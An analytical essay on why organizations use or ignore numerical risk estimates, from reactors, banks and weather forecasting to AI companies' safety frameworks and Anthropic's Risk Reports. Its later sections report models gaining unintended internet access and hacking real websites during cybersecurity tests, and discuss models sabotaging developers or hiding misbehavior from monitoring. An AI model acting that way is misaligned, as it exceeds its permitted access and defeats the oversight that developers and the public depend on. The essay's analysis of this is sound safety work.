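Michael Power, a professor of accounting, thinks fear of blame can also make organizations produce more risk assessments. *The Risk Management of Everything* (Power, 2004) distinguishes primary risks, such as an error in a company's accounts, from secondary ones, such as a lawsuit against the auditor who missed it. Organizations, he argues, spend more and more of their effort on secondary risks, building up documents to show that everyone followed the procedure. For example, he says universities now write such cautious student references that employers hire consultants to check on applicants instead. His evidence is thin, and he admits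 that his impression of the trend in accounting came partly from leafing through 20 years of trade magazines.

Blame seems to discourage numbers that people must answer for themselves and to encourage numbers that someone else has to answer for. An analyst who writes "70%" is offering her own judgment, while a bank's risk manager who reports value at risk from an approved model can point to the supervisor who approved it. The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) notes that working analysts often have to answer more for following procedures than for being accurate. Analysts might therefore have resisted percentages less if a required procedure had produced them, though no agency seems to have tried this for long enough to find out.

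### Information for show

In 1981 Martha Feldman and James March tried to explain why organizations collect so much information and then ignore it. According to a summary of their paper on the management blog Eight to Late (2012), gathering a lot of information makes a manager look competent, whether or not it affects the decision. The people who gather it are often not the ones who decide. And a decision that turns out badly looks worse if nobody asked for an analysis first.

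Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, apply a similar idea to whole departments and procedures. Organizations adopt those that society considers rational, because investors, courts and governments distrust organizations without them. They then keep these departments and procedures separate from the daily work they might disrupt. Economic forecasts, for example, can help justify a company's plans even if nobody reads or believes them, and can help managers show after a failure that they proceeded prudently.

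The idea that organizations adopt quantitative risk assessment for show fits the banks that kept one group of risk staff for the regulators and another for the people making deals. It also fits the NRC, whose staff mostly cited the Reactor Safety Study for conclusions they had reached in other ways. It fits the intelligence agencies' prediction market less well. An agency that wanted forecasts for show would presumably have made sure people saw them, but many analysts knew little about the market's record.

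Meyer and Rowan's account is most useful for predicting when this separation will occur. An organization whose product customers can inspect, such as a carmaker, has to be good at making it, while one whose product is hard to judge, such as a school, depends more on having the right credentials and programs. Intelligence reports are closer to schooling. A trading desk's profit or loss is visible every evening, and banks developed value at risk for their own use before any supervisor asked for it.

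### Distrust

The historian Theodore Porter (1996), in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, calls quantification "a technology of distance." Members of a close group can rely on each other's judgment, but they need rules that anyone can check to persuade strangers. On this view, officials turn to numbers when they are too weak to get their judgment accepted on trust.

His main example is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and waterways. A 1936 law required the benefits of a flood-control project to exceed its costs. The members of Congress who oversaw the Corps wanted projects in their own districts and rarely examined its arithmetic. Electric utilities and railroads, which stood to lose business to public dams and canals, examined it closely. They asked how the Corps had estimated future freight and why it had chosen a particular interest rate. They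 seldom won, but the Corps had to explain its methods in more and more detail.

Several of the cases began with outside pressure or scrutiny. The Atomic Energy Commission ordered its reactor study under pressure from a senator, the courts and opponents of nuclear power. Intelligence analysts work in closed groups whose reasoning outsiders rarely see, and percentages entered their official standards only after the Iraq failure led Congress to order reviews. Britain had a style of regulation that Issues in Science and Technology's *In Numbers We Trust* describes as closed, informal and paternalistic. Its nuclear regulator published limits on tolerable risk after a long public inquiry exposed it to outside scrutiny.

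Porter's account also explains the later history of bank models. When supervisors stopped trusting the banks' estimates, they imposed standard formulas that left less to judgment. American accountants lost a similar argument in the 1920s and 1930s. Their leaders insisted that a company's figures could mislead without a professional's interpretation, but regulators wanted uniform categories because they feared investors would otherwise lose confidence.

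But distrust can also lead an organization to avoid calculating risk. When NASA was selling the shuttle to a doubtful Congress, an honest risk estimate would have added to the doubts. Porter's account is also better at explaining why officials publish numbers than at explaining whether anyone inside the organization uses them.

### Authority and gaming

A method can also threaten the people whose judgment it replaces. Samotin and colleagues suggest that intelligence managers who built their careers on knowing a region or a subject had reason to resist the prediction market. Probabilistic risk assessment had the opposite effect on many engineers, because it needed their knowledge of the pumps and valves. Leaving experts in charge may make a method easier to accept, but Kent's table left the judgment with the analysts and still failed.

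When a number determines who gets something valuable, people try to influence the number. In the late 1930s the Corps of Engineers and the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation dams, both wanted to build a large dam on the Kings River in California. A presidential directive gave the project to the Corps if most of the benefits came from flood control, and to the Bureau if most came from irrigation. As Porter recounts, each agency measured benefits in its own way, and the results contradicted each other. The open political fight lasted more than a decade.

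Porter sees the same struggle in taxation. Accountants find loopholes, the authorities write new rules to close them, and the accountants look for loopholes in the new rules. Bank capital rules have followed this pattern since 1988. But gaming can only explain what goes wrong after a number has gained some power, so it doesn't explain the case of Kent's table, which nobody had a reason to game.

### Good reasons to say no

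The neglect of numbers often needs no special explanation, though all these theories assume it does. An official may reasonably refuse to rely on figures that nobody can check, such as a reactor's estimated chance of melting down or a bank's estimated worst operational loss in 1,000 years.

Intelligence agencies have made a version of this argument. According to Tetlock and Mellers, the agencies gave three official reasons for avoiding numerical probabilities: numbers would imply more rigor than the analysts intended, words already expressed the uncertainty, and many of the events were unique. Tetlock and Mellers dismiss the first two, since a reader cannot tell whether "quite possible" means 10% or 70%. They take the third more seriously because analysts had no table of similar cases from which to calculate the chance that the Soviet Union would collapse.

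They reply that a probability can express a degree of belief, and that scoring many such beliefs shows how much the analysts know. This is convincing for people who forecast hundreds of events, because their record is informative even if each event is unique. It doesn't help much with a single estimate of a very rare disaster, because scoring can't test that estimate.

Kaplan and Mikes go further and argue that in most risk management, objective measurement is impossible and judgment should often dominate. One of their cases is the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which runs NASA's robotic planetary missions and lost two Mars spacecraft in 1999. One disappeared because some of the navigation analysis used English units instead of metric ones. The other probably fell the last 40 meters to the surface after a software fault shut off its descent engine too early. The laboratory's risk staff had been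 working through quality checklists. The laboratory then hired an experienced engineer, Gentry Lee, who had project teams list every risk they could think of, make a plan for each one and track how the plans developed. Lee's method was useful even without a probability for the whole mission, and such a figure would not have revealed that two groups of engineers were using different units.

In the disasters they have studied, Kaplan and Mikes repeatedly found that people had warning signs beforehand and did not act on them. This suggests that better estimates would have made little difference. But hindsight makes the finding look stronger than it is, because investigators search for warnings after an accident, and hardly anyone counts similar warnings that weren't followed by one. Better estimates might still have helped, since probabilities can help people decide which of many ambiguous warnings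 deserve attention.

People also ignore numbers that clearly bear on their decisions. Samotin and colleagues cite a study in which telling homeowners their flood risk had almost no effect on their willingness to buy flood insurance. So an official's lack of interest in a probability is weak evidence that the probability was useless.

One way to tell a good reason from an excuse is to see whether the organization doubts welcome numbers as much as unwelcome ones. The NRC did reasonably well by this standard. It disowned an estimate that had helped its case for nuclear power, though only after a congressman's complaint and an outside review. The Basel Committee ended the use of operational risk models for cautious and reckless banks alike. NASA's shuttle managers did badly, distrusting a contractor's estimate of 1 in 40 for booster failure but accepting 1 in 100,000 on weaker evidence.

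The quality of the numbers therefore explains the restrictions in nuclear power and banking better than any theory about blame or display. It doesn't explain NASA's choice. It also doesn't explain what happened to the prediction market, since the market's forecasts were easy to check and at least reasonably accurate.

### Chances of rain

The clearest success is the American rain forecast. Wilks's *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts* traces recognizably modern probability forecasts to a 1920 paper. In the mid-1950s, the US Weather Bureau (now the National Weather Service) and the private Travelers Weather Service tested rain probabilities in selected places. The Bureau made them an official part of its forecasts nationwide in 1965.

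A "30% chance of rain" has an exact meaning. It is the probability that at least a hundredth of an inch will fall at a particular spot during the forecast period. The chance of rain somewhere in the whole area can be much higher. In 1966 the meteorologist Edward Epstein worked out the relationship for circular showers scattered at random over a circular forecast area. If each shower covers a fraction Q of that area, then

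1 − chance somewhere = (1 − chance at one spot)^((1 + 1/√Q)²)

If each shower covers a hundredth of the area, the exponent is (1 + 10)² = 121. A 1% chance of rain at any one spot then means a 1 − 0.99¹²¹ ≈ 70% chance of rain somewhere in the area.

*Misinterpretations of Precipitation Probability Forecasts* (Murphy, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1980) reports that forecasters and the public both resisted the probability forecasting program at first. Some meteorologists wanted to drop the numbers because people misunderstood them. The researchers gave a questionnaire to 79 people in Eugene, Oregon, mostly students, to find out what they misunderstood. Only 39% knew that a 30% forecast referred to a single spot. But only 28% gave the right answer for a forecast that said rain was "likely," so removing the numbers would not have removed the confusion. Respondents had much less trouble with the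 probabilities themselves, and two-thirds found numbers more useful than the alternatives. Asked why forecasters give probabilities, 7 people chose the answer that it keeps forecasts from ever being completely wrong.

The forecasters were confused too. In *Probability Forecasts*, Murphy and Winkler (1974) surveyed 689 of them seven years after the national launch and concluded that they needed training in probability. About half said their idea of how the public would read the number affected their forecasts. Some shifted their forecasts toward a plain yes or no, and others toward the usual frequency of rain for the season. So the program didn't depend on everyone understanding it first.

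It did produce evidence very quickly. Epstein showed how someone who half trusts a forecaster should learn from results. Suppose the forecaster's stated probability is ρ, and the user gives it as much weight as L past observations. After n such forecasts, with rain following r of them, the user's estimate becomes

(L × ρ + r) / (L + n)

At the start of the program Epstein set L at about 10, which meant that when the Bureau forecast 50%, he thought the true frequency of rain could easily be anywhere from 20% to 80%. Suppose the Bureau then makes 400 forecasts of 50%, and it rains after 160 of them. The estimate becomes (5 + 160) / 410, or about 40%, with a standard deviation of about 2.4 percentage points. Users could then read "50%" as 40%, and forecasters could correct their forecasts.

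The official weather forecasts needed little correction in practice, and Wilks describes them as very well calibrated over many years. Half a year of national data from 1980 contained about 12,000 forecasts. Murphy and Winkler's *Probability forecasting in meteorology* (1984) calls the field unique in having such large sets of evaluated probability forecasts. Bickel, Floehr and Kim later analyzed 7 million forecasts from a single year. Reactor regulators will never have a comparable record because meltdowns are too rare.

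Weather forecasts can be distorted too. Bickel and Kim (2008) checked forecasts from The Weather Channel, a commercial broadcaster, at 42 places over 14 months. Its near-term probabilities between 40% and 90% were well calibrated, but overall it overstated the chance of rain, especially from April to September. In forecasts more than six days ahead, it avoided giving a 50% chance. Bickel and Kim trace some of these errors to the company's forecasting procedure. Another possible cause is that viewers complain more when they get wet than when they carry an umbrella for nothing. Outsiders could detect the bias because anyone can find out whether it rained.

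Rain probabilities are also useful to people with very different problems. Suppose a builder can cover fresh concrete for $200, and rain on uncovered concrete costs $1,000. It rains on 30% of days. Without a forecast the builder should cover the concrete every day, because leaving it open would cost 0.3 × $1,000 = $300 on average. Now suppose the forecast is 10% on half the days and 50% on the other half. The builder can leave the concrete open on the drier days, at an average cost of $100, and cover it on the others:

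(100 + 200) / 2 = $150 a day, a saving of $50

As in the embassy example, a forecast has no value to someone whose decision it can't change. Wilks sets out such calculations in general form. They show how much sensible users could gain from a forecast, but they don't measure how much real users benefit. The program's long life is better evidence that people want the numbers than that they use them well.

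Daily feedback can't be the whole explanation, because the intelligence agencies' prediction market also got clear answers, usually within months. The Weather Service had two other advantages. It was responsible for the forecasts and routinely included probabilities in them, so even skeptical forecasters had to supply them and readers didn't have to look for them. It also had almost no stake in the answer, since an 80% chance of rain doesn't threaten the agency's budget or suggest that its last decision was a mistake. The shuttle's managers had much more at stake. *Ignorant Decision Making and Educated Inertia* presents a theoretical model in which political conflict inside an organization leads it to forgo learning altogether.

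### Five conditions

The table rates the main cases on five conditions. "Standing rule" means a regulation or official program calls for the number. "Benefit" means the people who produce or use the number gain from it. An answer is "survivable" if the organization could report a bad number without seriously endangering its program, finances or reputation.

| Case | Fast feedback | Standing rule | Benefit | Responsible office | Survivable answer | Result |
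|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kent's table, 1950s–60s | No | No | Little | No | Yes | Symbolic |
| Pentagon percentages, 1976–79 | Poorly tracked | Briefly | Some | While sponsors stayed | Yes | Faded |
| Prediction market, 2010–20 | Yes | No | Little | No lasting one | Yes | Symbolic |
| Official verbal grades for intelligence, since 2015 | No | Yes | Little | Yes | Yes | Rarely used, by one account |
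| NASA's crewed flights, to 1986 | No | No | No | No | No | Rejected |
| Overall reactor risk, 1975–79 | No | No | As reassurance | Yes | Only if low | Restricted |
| Changes to nuclear plants, since 1998 | For parts, not meltdowns | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually | Advisory, lasting |
| Aviation's one-in-a-billion limit | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually | Advisory, lasting |
| Banks' trading models, since 1996 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not when capital is short | Binding, then restricted |
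| Banks' operational risk models | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not when capital is short | Binding, then ended |
| Rain probabilities, since 1965 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Advisory, lasting |

Whether anyone uses the numbers seems to depend most on having a standing rule, a responsible office and a benefit to the people involved. The five cases that had all three reached advisory or binding use, and none of the other six sustained it. The official verbal grades had a rule and an office, but these weren't enough, probably because analysts gained little from using the grades carefully.

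A method can last without fast feedback, as in aviation, and can disappear despite having it, as the prediction market did. Fast feedback matters more for whether the estimates can be trusted. Banks gained from low estimates of both trading risk and operational risk, but supervisors still allow the trading models, which they can check daily, and no longer allow the operational ones. An organization is also less likely to understate a risk if it can survive a high estimate. An aircraft manufacturer whose estimate is too high can usually redesign the part, although it would rather not. It also gains less from a low estimate because a separate rule prohibits designs in which a single failure could be catastrophic.

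The lasting cases without later restrictions are all advisory, and both binding cases come from banking. This could mean binding numbers encourage people to game them, or only that banks are unusually good at gaming them.

Eleven cases can't support much more than this. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, and most of the combinations in the table occur once or not at all. The cases also differ in ways that the table leaves out, such as secrecy and the amount of money at stake. Historians write about famous failures but may overlook a hospital or an insurer that uses risk estimates every day. The ratings depend on judgment, and a rater who knows that a method survived can easily find a "responsible office." A standing rule may be a result of success, since organizations tend to write rules for methods they already value. A better test would cover every risk method that a group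 of organizations adopted in the same few years, with the conditions rated by someone who didn't yet know which methods had lasted.

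## 2023–2026: AI companies set thresholds for capabilities instead of risk

In September 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first policy on when an AI model becomes too capable to train or release without extra safeguards. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have since adopted similar safety frameworks. Laws in California, New York and the European Union build on them. The frameworks mostly set thresholds for what a model can do, rather than for how likely it is to cause harm.

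### What a framework contains

A company identifies the disasters it wants to prevent and sets a capability threshold for each. Staff then test important new models. They have to try hard to draw out a model's full ability, because a poor result may only reflect poor prompts. If the company can't rule out that a model has reached a threshold, it must add safeguards before going further with that model.

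Anthropic took this step in May 2025 for models that might help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Its safeguards include filters that block dangerous conversations, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and protection against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states no acceptable probability for any disaster, and neither do the frameworks that four competitors published in 2025. OpenAI's, from April, defines "High" and "Critical" levels of capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but puts no number on likelihood. Google DeepMind's, from September, describes some of its levels by the extra expected harm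 on a severe scale, without specifying how much expected harm is too much. Meta's, from February, bases its thresholds on whether a model would uniquely enable someone to cause a catastrophe.

xAI's framework of August 2025 looks more like a numerical risk limit. The company would release a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions, on subjects such as biological weapons, and gave dishonest answers in less than half of a standard test. But these are benchmark scores, which measure the model's behavior on a fixed set of questions. To get from the first score to a risk, an analyst would need something like

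extra attacks per year = people who try × chance the model helps × chance the help is decisive

Suppose 20 people a year ask a model for help with an attack, and the help would be decisive for 1 in 1,000 of them. If the model helps 5% of them, it causes 20 × 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.001 extra attacks a year, or one every thousand years. If 2,000 people ask, it causes one every ten years, though its benchmark score is the same. The 5% could also be too low for people who keep rewording their question. If each new wording has an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, someone who tries 14 wordings has a 51% chance of getting at least one.

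*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) graded all 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. The criteria reward companies for resembling older industries, so a low score doesn't prove that a framework works badly. The grades also cover only written policies and are weak evidence of whether companies follow them. But the study does confirm that almost no company had defined in numbers how much risk it would tolerate.

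### From fixed tests to arguments

Anthropic's first policy contained more numbers than its later ones. For example, its tests were supposed to give early warning, with a safety buffer equal to a sixfold increase in effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). Anthropic dropped the buffer in October 2024 because the science of testing couldn't support a confident figure. In one field, its staff had not designed the tests to establish the buffer.

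The same revision ended tests specified in advance. Staff instead had to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic argued, correctly, that fixed tests can miss new dangers or set off alarms too early. But a company also has more trouble explaining away its model's failure on a test that was fixed in advance.

As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would "keep risks below acceptable levels," but it gave no figure for "acceptable." In the same month that Anthropic put its security standard into force, it also narrowed the standard to no longer cover sophisticated insiders at the company. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could steal a model and that those few hardly affected the risk.

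Koessler and colleagues had accepted capability thresholds because capabilities are easier to test than risks. Anthropic's experience suggests that this advantage is smaller than it seemed. By early 2026, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic (2026) calls this a "zone of ambiguity." The company had supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were unclear. Such studies also take so long that stronger models are available by the time they end.

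A similar problem arose with the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic's policy required a detailed case for safety once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On February 10, 2026, the company determined that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached that level, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). Two weeks later, a new version of the policy no longer contained the threshold.

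### Version 3

The new version, published on February 24, 2026, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It will keep its existing protections, publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and set public goals in a "roadmap." The harder requirements, such as security that could stop foreign governments from stealing a model, became recommendations to the industry. Anthropic dropped its promise to keep the absolute risk from its own models at an acceptable level whatever its competitors do.

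Under the recommendations, developers would make a "strong argument" about future models instead of following fixed lists of safeguards. For example, a developer would argue that its models will not make small groups "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. This is nearly a risk threshold, since it limits an increase in probability, but it doesn't include a number. If a model raised the yearly chance of catastrophe from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, one reader might call the increase significant because the risk had doubled, while another might call it insignificant because the chance had risen by only 1 in 1,000.

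Anthropic gave three reasons for the change: ambiguous test results made it hard to persuade others to act, the political climate had turned against regulation, and no company could meet the highest requirements alone. The research organization RAND had described security against the most capable state hackers as currently impossible. Anthropic also argued that if it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

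Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also defended it as a way to make risk assessments more honest. As Williams and Freund summarize the argument, Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a higher threshold had been crossed, because doing so would have forced it to adopt very costly safeguards or even pause. Banks short of capital had a similar reason to report a low value at risk. Karnofsky thinks that commitments work best when they are ambitious but achievable, and that a rigid promise about an unpredictable technology can force a company to do the wrong thing.

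Williams and Freund reply that without the promise to pause, Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking the promise would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators, they argue, while a Risk Report in which Anthropic rates the danger as high and justifies going ahead would draw less. They also fear that other companies will copy the looser commitments without the new reports. If companies really can't act alone, they add, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, finds it odd for a company not to try very hard to do at least what it thinks everyone should have to do.

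On balance, Williams and Freund came to prefer the new version because they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused under the old one. The old promise also had an escape clause, which in 2023 covered only an extreme emergency. From the second version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards.

Karnofsky's point about incentives seems right. If little happens when Anthropic declares a threshold crossed, its staff can judge models more freely, but the declaration also protects the public less. Bank supervisors faced the same conflict and chose to keep the consequences and restrict the banks' models, but Anthropic had no supervisor who could do that.

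Anthropic still makes some binding promises. If it is about to develop a model that could automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it must delay until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained. It must also match its competitors' protections if they all have such arguments. But Anthropic decides whether either situation exists, and it concedes in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell.

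Some of Anthropic's public goals are easier to check. One was to build an internal system that finds ways past its biological and chemical filters at least as well as all the participants in its reward program combined. The company's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it compared the two on rewards offered between April and September 2026 and declared the goal met in October, almost three months early. This is useful evidence about the filters, though Anthropic graded the result itself.

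On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Anthropic paused even though it had dropped its promise to do so. But if a pause depends on the chief executive's judgment, he can also decide to end it, much as the Pentagon's use of percentages faded after its sponsors left.

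### Twice as fast

The policy's most precise threshold is for automated research. Since the spring and summer of 2026, Anthropic has considered it crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic also considers it crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further.

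The policy explains doubling with an example. If developers normally use three times as much computing power each year, and better algorithms make it three times as effective, the yearly gain is

3 × 3 = 9 times

At double the speed, one year brings two years' progress, so the gain is

9 × 9 = 81 times

The threshold compares the pace of progress with both the expected pace and the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to the research. Suppose that progress would have slowed to a factor of 3 a year without AI's help, and AI keeps it at 9. AI has then doubled the speed by fitting two years of progress into one (3 × 3 = 9), but the threshold has not been crossed. Anthropic made this explicit in July 2026, explaining that the threshold should capture the start of dramatic self-improvement. A steady pace may continue without accelerating.

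This is a reasonable definition of acceleration, but Anthropic revised it twice within five months of introducing it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the same blogger, thezvi, expects Anthropic and its competitors to take thresholds seriously but not literally. He thinks they will probably rewrite a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and will act on an obviously dangerous model even if it crosses none. He would rather they honored a threshold even when it seems wrong, because he expects companies in a hurry to find excuses.

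### "Very low" and "low"

The Risk Reports face Sherman Kent's old problem, since Anthropic rates the danger in words. The first one, Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026, gave four ratings:

| Threat | Rating |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by a model with access to an important organization's systems | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research that speeds up dangerous technologies | Very low |
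| Known kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| New kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

"Very low but not negligible" is presumably higher than "very low," but a reader can't tell by how much. The summary below the ratings describes all four risks as "low," so "low" means both one particular grade and any grade up to it.

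The report does give a number for one kind of sabotage risk. Anthropic prioritizes sabotage that could greatly raise the chance of a later global catastrophe, for example by 50% or more. But this increase is relative, so a 50% rise adds 0.05 percentage points to a 0.1% chance and 5 percentage points to a 10% chance.

In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the danger of models acting against their developers' intentions, known as misalignment, "very low, but not fully negligible." The rating was still "very low" when Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos 5, its most capable model at that point, but it rose to "low" in August 2026. Anthropic explained that it had become less certain after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

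The August report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), builds its rating from parts. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sets out the structure. Anthropic divides the total expected harm into harm through eight pathways that it has studied, harm through other pathways, and harm from misalignment that someone creates deliberately. It calls the last two low. For the eight pathways, it adds up three kinds of misalignment and breaks each down as

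risk = probability that it exists × harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards don't prevent

The levels come out roughly as follows:

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it exists | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known, because staff have seen examples | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, and present in many situations | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, and limited to particular situations | Low for probability and harm combined | | Low |

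Anthropic says on its website that Risk Reports "quantify risk," but the risk levels here are given in words. The August report carefully defines terms such as "misalignment" and "severe," and thezvi discusses those definitions one by one, but none of them covers "low" or "very low."

Without numbers, nobody can carry out the multiplication. In the first row, suppose "high" means 90% and "low" means a tenth, with harm measured as a share of a full catastrophe. Known misalignment then contributes

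0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009, or about 1 in 110

If "low" means a hundredth, it contributes

0.9 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00009, or about 1 in 11,000

If two readers' interpretations of "low" differ by a factor of ten, their estimates of the result differ by a factor of 100. Both could still accept every step of Anthropic's argument without noticing that they disagree.

The argument is also vulnerable to what reactor engineers call a common-cause failure, because much of it depends on the claim that the models probably can't hide misbehavior from the company's monitoring. If that claim is wrong, tests that found nothing are much weaker evidence, and several of the other claims fail too, as Anthropic acknowledges. According to thezvi, the claims together supported "very low," and Anthropic chose "low" because it was less sure of them.

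That adjustment makes sense. Suppose the risk is 1 in 10,000 if the argument is sound and 1 in 100 if it is not, and an analyst is 95% sure that it is sound:

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0006

The total risk is six times what it would be if the argument were sound, and most of it comes from the 5% chance that the argument is wrong. If Anthropic had used numbers, it could have shown how much of its change came from the possibility that its reasoning was wrong.

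The blogger doubts that Anthropic would notice serious misbehavior. He points to cybersecurity tests in which, by his account, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only in a later review, which it began after events at OpenAI. He still agrees that "low" was about right for the models of that time.

The new rating does not appear to have changed any decisions. Anthropic said it had no plans to release Model 2, an internal model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, but it told Axios that Model 2 was one of many experimental versions it never intended to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*). Under the policy, a move from "very low" to "low" triggers no action by itself. The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy decide whether the assessment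 is adequate and what to do next.

### METR's reviews

Anthropic also gave non-public material to METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and invited it to review the section on automated research in its February report. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about what the model could do. METR criticized the survey's small sample, wording, and coarse answer options, and noted that people are poorly calibrated on such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no." Even if all 16 had said no, the survey could not have ruled out substantial disagreement among the staff. If 17% of a large staff would have said yes, a random sample of 16 would still contain only noes about 5% of the time (0.83¹⁶).

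METR nonetheless agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests and because nobody had reported the model automating a whole field after its release. So the rating was probably right, but Anthropic's evidence alone gave readers little reason to believe it. Lewis's reviewers had made a similar criticism of the Reactor Safety Study.

Anthropic admitted that by August its most concrete test tasks no longer registered improvements in its models, and that this made it less confident. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use on July 15 was low. But METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

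The policy requires such an outside review when a report covers a model past the threshold for automated research and the public version omits important information. Otherwise, it requires one only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, requests it. Anthropic could redact non-public information from METR's November review, though METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. The NRC also chose its own reviewers in 1977, but it was answering to a congressional committee.

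### OpenAI reaches "Critical"

OpenAI's 2025 framework had a stricter rule for its highest level of danger, "Critical". A model was Critical in cybersecurity if it could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. A "High" model needed adequate safeguards before release, but a Critical one needed them during development too. OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards would be enough for a Critical model, and the framework required it to halt further development of such a model until it had.

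In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of its upcoming model Astra because it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities, Axios reported. OpenAI later gave the Critical rating to both GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. In December, when GPT-6.2 Astra was already publicly available, the UK AI Security Institute reported that both models, with their safeguards off, had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The institute said this supported the rating.

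The threshold did affect a decision, since it delayed a release at a company with strong commercial reasons to hurry, whereas no one can show that Anthropic's change from "very low" to "low" affected one. But the 2025 rule called for a halt only until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI itself decides what counts as adequate. A risk threshold would also have required an estimate of how likely a serious attack was with the safeguards in place. The rating doesn't provide that estimate, because it describes what the model can do without them.

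The two companies also disagree about which dangers belong in a framework. Version 3 of Anthropic's framework no longer mentions cyber operations, which earlier versions listed as an ability to assess. Williams and Freund suggest that the company may consider cyberattacks unlikely to be catastrophic. If so, the same ability can lead to the highest rating at one company and fall outside the main categories at the other. Neither company has published a probability that would help settle the disagreement.

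### The turn to marginal risk

OpenAI's 2025 framework also lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Meta's test of whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe likewise depends on what else is available. Both companies consider marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what would exist without it.

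This is often a sensible question. If people can already get the same help from a search engine, withholding a model protects nobody. But the answer can be misleading when several companies ask the question separately. Suppose the yearly chance of some disaster is 1% without advanced models and 5% if at least one company offers one. Five companies offer equally good models. If any one of them withdrew its model, the chance would stay at 5%, so each can truthfully report a marginal risk of zero, even though together they have added 4 percentage points.

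Anthropic's Risk Reports partly address this by also estimating the absolute risk if every developer had similar models and practices. In the example, that estimate would show the 4 points. Under the policy, if Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must compare itself with its competitors, explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the marginal argument is a major factor in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

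American nuclear regulators also judge a proposed change by how much risk it adds, but unless the increase is very small, they check the plant's total risk against a limit too. The AI frameworks have no such limit, so Anthropic's board could approve one small addition after another to a risk that everyone agrees is high, and each competitor's model would become part of the baseline for the next decision.

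## 2024–2026: Researchers try to put numbers on AI risk

Almost no AI company has stated in numbers how much risk it would accept. To do so, it would have to choose a limit and estimate whether its models stay under it. Since 2024, researchers have worked on both tasks.

Koessler and colleagues argued for such limits in 2024. In one of their examples, a company's system may not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. This limits the harm that people care about, while a capability threshold only describes what a system can do. Limits on different dangers would also help a company see where more safety work is most useful. The company could choose how to stay under each limit, so it wouldn't have to commit years ahead to safeguards that may turn out to be useless. And a company that has set a limit beforehand will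 find it harder to decide that a model's risk is acceptable just because the model was expensive and is ready for release.

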